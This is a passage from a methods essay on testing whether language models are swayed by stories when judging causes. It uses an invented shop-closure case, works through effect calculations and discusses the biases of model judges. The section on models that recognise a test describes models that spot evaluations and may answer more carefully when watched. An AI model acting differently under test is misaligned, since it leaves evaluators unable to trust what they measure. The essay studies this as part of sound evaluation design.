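The other is a rival story. The tester adds a rent rise in March to every version of the case, then writes one story about the owner's fight with the county and another about the fight with the landlord. Both contain all the facts. A model that follows the story should blame the ban more after the first and the rent more after the second. Because both texts are stories, a general difference between stories and lists can't explain the result.

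### Calculating the two effects

The tester asks how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the shop would have survived the year if the cars had stayed. This is the probability of necessity in plain words. Suppose a model's average answers are as follows.

| | Story | Bare chronology | Added by the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Weak evidence | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Added by strong evidence | 15 | 35 | |

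The evidence effect is the average rise from weak to strong evidence, and the story effect is the average rise from chronology to story:

evidence effect = [(80 − 65) + (70 − 35)] / 2 = 25

story effect = [(80 − 70) + (65 − 35)] / 2 = 20

This model uses the evidence, but the story affects its answers almost as much. The story adds 30 points when the evidence is weak and 10 when it is strong, so weak evidence with a story gets 65, nearly as much as strong evidence without one. This is worrying because people who ask why something happened often have little evidence and a good story.

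Some of the difference between 30 and 10 could be because a rating of 70 has less room to rise. The tester can check this by converting the ratings to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which stretch the ends of the scale. On this scale, the story adds 1.24 when the evidence is weak and 0.54 when it is strong, so its effect is still more than twice as large in the weak case.

Each of the four answers could be right by itself. If the county drew lots, the closure rates put the probability of necessity between 67% and 100%, so 70 and 80 are both possible. If it chose declining streets, the rates set no limits, so 35 and 65 are possible too. The problem is that the model gave both 35 and 65 for the same facts. The story effect can therefore reveal a fault even when nobody can write a reliable answer key.

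The two effects have to be read together, as these invented models show.

| Model | Strong, story | Strong, bare | Weak, story | Weak, bare | Evidence effect | Story effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 80 | 80 | 35 | 35 | 45 | 0 |
| Follows the story | 75 | 35 | 75 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| Doubts everything | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The model that gives every version a low rating has a story effect of zero, which is the ideal score. It still fails because half of the versions support the causal claim, and its answer of 20 for those is far below the justified minimum of 67.

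### Noticing evidence and using it

A small evidence effect could mean that the model didn't identify drawing lots as better evidence, or that it did but didn't use this in its answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these possibilities. They wrote 500 scenarios. In some, two sources disagreed and one had a better record of being right. They asked models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account they would support. Then they swapped the records and checked whether the models' choices changed.

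| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

All four models could identify the better source, but they differed widely in how much this affected their choice. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points when Zhang and colleagues varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence, so it wasn't ignoring evidence in general. A model may therefore respond strongly to one kind of evidence and hardly at all to another. The shop test should include several kinds, such as lotteries, sales records and the timing of a decision.

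As a similar check, the tester can ask the model which way of choosing streets makes the closure rates more informative. This question needs a separate conversation because it would give the model a hint in the main test. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding a rule about how to weigh evidence greatly increased the effect of a source's record in two Qwen models. The main prompts should therefore contain no advice about weighing evidence, or the test will measure how well the model follows that advice.

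### Disclosing opposite outcomes

To measure the inevitability shift, the tester stops the case on 3 March, when the parking bays are removed. The tester gives one copy of the model no ending, tells a second that the shop closed within a year, and tells a third that it was still open a year later. The tester then asks all three how likely closure and survival were, based only on what people knew on 3 March.

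| What the model knows | Closing | Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| No ending | 30% | 70% |
| The shop closed | 55% | 45% |
| The shop survived | 15% | 85% |

Disclosing the closure raises its probability by 25 points, and disclosing survival raises its probability by 15:

average inevitability shift = [(55 − 30) + (85 − 70)] / 2 = 20

Because the chances of closing and surviving add up to 100%, the foresight estimate cancels out of this average. The shift is therefore half the gap between the estimates from the two copies given an ending, (55 − 15) / 2. Those two copies get exactly the same question, which avoids the wording problem in Jhang's experiment.

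The foresight copy is still useful. Its answer of 30% matches the closure rate in the case, so the model read the figures correctly. An answer of 50% would suggest that the model thought the ban was unusually dangerous before it learned any ending.

Learning an outcome can justify a higher estimate if it reveals hidden facts about the shop, so the question mentions only what people knew in March. The right answer is 30% whether the county drew lots or chose declining streets, and with or without the story, because 30% of the shops on car-free streets closed in every version. If the model's estimate rises when the evidence against the ban gets stronger, the model is confusing what caused the closure with how likely the closure was.

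Each case has four versions and three states of knowledge, which makes twelve conversations about likelihood. The question about the cause of the closure adds four more. With 60 cases and ten repeats, each model gives 9,600 answers.

Most of the cases should be invented, so that the model can't remember the outcome and the tester knows the right probability. In some of them, the story should suggest that the shop will thrive, since a story about a doomed shop makes closure seem more natural than survival. A smaller set of real events from well after the model's knowledge cutoff would show whether the results hold beyond invented cases. Only one of the endings offered for each real event would be true, so the model must not have web access, or it could look up what happened.

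### Scoring what the model writes

A rating alone doesn't show what a user would read. Before giving the number, the model should answer the plain question "Why did the shop close?" These are two invented answers to the version with weak evidence and a story:

- "The shop closed because its customers could no longer park. Once the bays had gone it was only a matter of time, though other factors may have played a part."
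- "The car ban may have closed the shop, but the county chose streets that were already losing shops, so the closure rates don't settle it. The shop's takings before and after 3 March would help."

The grader records five things about each answer. The range in the last row comes from a follow-up question.

| | Parking answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the causal claim | Definite | Possible |
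| Specific alternatives | None | The street was already in decline |
| Missing evidence | None | Takings before and after the ban |
| Inevitability language | "Only a matter of time" | None |
| Probability that the ban made the difference | 85–95% | 10–90% |

The justified range here is 0–100%, so the parking answer is far too precise. In the strong version the range is 67–100%, so the cautious answer would be too weak, and an answer of 50% would be 17 points below the minimum. Graders therefore need a separate key for each version and should not reward caution for its own sake.

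The grader should give no credit for "Other factors may have played a part", because it would fit any closure. An alternative explanation counts only if it is specific to the case, and the grader should also note whether it affected the conclusion. Stock disclaimers are easy to detect by comparing versions. If a model adds the same warning to 90% of its answers about weak evidence and 88% of those about strong evidence, the user learns almost nothing from it.

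Hill's considerations can help graders spot what an answer relies on. A grader could, for example, ask whether the answer compares the shop with shops elsewhere, and whether the case contains the figures for that comparison. Graders shouldn't add the considerations up into a score, because the story would earn points without providing any evidence.

### Can a model do the grading?

Sixty cases, each in four versions and repeated ten times, produce 2,400 explanations per model, so testers will want another language model to grade them. The free-text scores depend on this grading, but the main effects don't, because they come from numbers that the tested model gives directly.

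Model judges vary a lot in quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that correlated model judges' scores with experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the lowest tended to involve open-ended counselling or complex clinical text. Judging explanations of why a shop closed is probably closer to those tasks than to the ones with high correlations.

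Narrow questions help model judges agree with human graders. In *LexRubric* (2026), a Qwen model agreed with legal experts on about 79% of individual scoring items. *BenGER* (2026) tested judges on German legal problems and found the best agreement with people on structured criteria. But the correlation with human graders on whether an answer reached the correct result fell from 0.76 for answers written by people to 0.62 for answers written by models. The lower figure is more relevant to the shop test, where models would write all the answers.

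Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same thing. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Lertprasertphakorn, 2026) compared 26 model judges with three human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. Where the marking rules didn't cover a missing citation, two examiners gave high marks and one gave very low marks. Both readings of the rules were coherent, but most of the models marked like the majority, and none consistently marked like the third examiner. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the scoring rules made model judges agree more with one another but not more with people.

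Irrelevant information can also bias a judge. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an attempt number and a randomly chosen low score, presented as the result of an earlier evaluation. This led seven of the eight models to give lower scores. The largest drop was 0.71 points, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

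Kapetanovic and colleagues tried remedies on only one text, where neither a warning to ignore the earlier score nor step-by-step analysis reduced the drop. A similar warning did prevent the average loss of accuracy in a separate task, sorting marketing messages into categories. Leaving out earlier scores is simpler and more reliable than asking a judge to ignore them.

Judges may also rewrite their reasons to fit a label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge pairs of summaries, each labelled as written by a language model or by older software. The labels were initially swapped. When the researchers corrected them, the models changed their verdicts in 75–85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The rate fell to 5–22% when the models first had to write notes, with supporting quotations, that they couldn't change later.

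This is promising, but the study gives no confidence intervals. The judges who wrote notes first also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. A tie was reasonable for summaries with the same content, but these judges may have changed fewer verdicts partly because they had expressed fewer preferences.

The biggest danger in the shop test is that the story also biases the judge. The judge might then accept a definite causal claim in the story version but mark the same claim as too strong in the bare version. To prevent this, the judge should see the answer and the plain list of facts but not the story, and should not be told which version the model received. It should score the five items one at a time, quoting the relevant words before giving each score.

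People would then grade a random sample of answers from every version without seeing the judge's scores. The tester should check how large the judge's errors are and whether they differ between versions. A judge that scores causal claims five points too high in every version leaves the story effect unchanged, but one that does so only for answers to stories adds five points to it.

### Models that recognise a test

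A question about 600 shops and a lottery resembles an exam question, and a model may be more careful if it recognises one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and newer models did better than older ones within each of the three companies' families. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test.

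A model that recognises a test doesn't always change its answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. The paper calls test recognition the blind spot of any behavioural instrument, and measures it instead of trying to remove it.

The shop test compares ratings between versions, so if the model recognizes the test and lowers every rating by ten points, both effects stay the same. The effects could change if one version looks more like a test than another. A county that draws lots is unusual, so the strong version may seem more artificial. If the model then rates that version more cautiously, the evidence effect will shrink. The tester could ask fresh copies of the model whether each version looks like a test and compare the answers.

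It also helps to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5% of their answers in every condition. Removing those answers showed that they did not explain the study's main result. The same reanalysis would be easy here but would miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it. If recognition makes a model more careful about stories in particular, the story effect could be larger in ordinary use than in the test.

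### Counting cases and comparing people

Models can answer the same prompt differently, so the tester has to repeat each prompt and average the results. The uncertainty should still depend on the number of cases. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 valid scores but calculated their uncertainty from the 20 texts being scored, because more scores of the same texts can't show what would happen with other texts.

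Suppose the average story effect is 20 points and it varies between cases with a standard deviation of 25. With 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 25/√60, or about 14 to 26. Treating the ten repeats of each case as separate cases would wrongly narrow the interval to about 18 to 22. The cases should also cover medicine, finance and other subjects, or the result may apply only to shops.

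People should answer the same questions as the models, but each person should see only one version of a case, because they couldn't forget it when judging another. Comparing their answers with a model's would show whether the model is more or less swayed by stories than its users are, but not which answers are right. Experts in causal inference could check the justified ranges separately.

The questions must be hard enough for an effect to show. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with 240 people, 77% answered all six questions correctly. Average accuracy was 88% with direct explanations and 92% with stories, and the main analysis was inconclusive about whether stories helped or hurt. The stories also described the correct causal model, so any improvement would have been a benefit of storytelling, not a bias.

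The tester should publish the cases, calculations and rules for excluding answers before collecting data. The plan should also state the smallest effect that would matter, perhaps five points. Jhang did this for 45 tests across several biases. Eleven showed an effect in a clear direction, but only one could confidently be called larger than the minimum Jhang had set.

### Results that would count against the hypothesis

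If models follow the story, the story effect should be more than five points, especially when the evidence is weak, and a rival story about the rent should lead the model to attribute less of the outcome to the ban. If stories also make outcomes seem inevitable, the inevitability shift should be larger with a story than with a chronology.

The clearest result against the hypothesis would be a large evidence effect together with a story effect whose whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. Failing to find a story effect isn't enough, because a small test can miss one. With the standard deviation of 25 used above, the test would need at least about 100 cases to get an interval that narrow, even if the measured average effect were exactly zero. The rival stories would also have to leave the model's ratings nearly unchanged.

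Some results would count against only part of the hypothesis. If disconnected details about the weather raised the ratings as much as the story did, the model would still be swayed by something other than evidence, but not by how well the events fit together. If the story effect were near zero but the inevitability shift were 20 points, the model would resist a plausible cause but still tend to overlook that the shop might have survived.
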